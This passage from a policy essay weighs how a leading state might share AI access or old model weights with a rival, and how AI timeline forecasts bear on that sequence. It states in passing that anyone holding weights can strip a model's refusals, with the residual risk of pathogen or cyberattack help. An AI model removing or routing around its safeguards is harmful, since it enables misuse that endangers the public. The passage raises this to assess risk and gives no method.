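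The argument from ageing fails when an old model is already dangerous. A newer model doesn't make an older one less able to help someone design a pathogen. The danger from cyberattacks declines somewhat once defenders have used newer models to find and repair the flaws the old one could exploit. Since anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals, the leader should ask what the most dangerous user could do with the model, however old it is.

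The benefit of having the weights also lasts longer if the rival uses them to build its next model. A state that runs thousands of copies as research assistants for eight months may end up with better methods and a narrower gap, and it keeps both after the weights are out of date. This risk grows as AI does more of the research.

The leader loses its incentive to comply if its lead becomes permanent. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. With a permanent lead, the leader could stop the deliveries without fearing a race, and old weights would do little to protect the rival. Stafford and Trager's model includes this case, in which the gap has grown too wide for the leader to keep sharing. A rival that expects this outcome will not restrain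 itself now in exchange for future models.

If AI progress stalls instead, the transferred weights stay close to the best available, and the leading state has little better to withhold. The rival's gain is then as permanent as critics of the transfer fear.

### Short and long forecasts

If the sequence began in January 2027 and each of its three steps took a year, the leader would make its final judgment in January 2030. Forecasters disagree about whether that would be too late or very early.

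Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. If it comes that soon, the first verdict would arrive too late to guide anything important.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Davidson updated strongly towards earlier automation and moderately on the question of continued acceleration. Early automation would leave fewer years in which to test the rival. Continued acceleration could turn a lead of eight months into a decisive one, so that neither rolling access nor old weights would reassure a state that had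 fallen behind.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's advances in mathematics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

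By Erdil's numbers, there is about a 20% chance that an explosion would interrupt the sequence before its second verdict, and a good chance that the leader could finish all three steps with years to spare. Those odds are good enough to try API access, because the leader can cancel it if AI suddenly accelerates. They are less reassuring if the leader is considering putting its best model on the rival's soil in 2028.

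If AI improves slowly, the leader can take more than a year over each step and restart a test when a new ability appears. It would also have to think harder before sharing weights, because each model would take longer to become obsolete.

Under either forecast, if the leader promised in 2027 to hand over its latest weights in 2030, it would be promising a model whose abilities nobody can yet describe. The leader could instead promise a specified level of capability. It would then know what it was giving away, but the rival might already have that capability by 2030.
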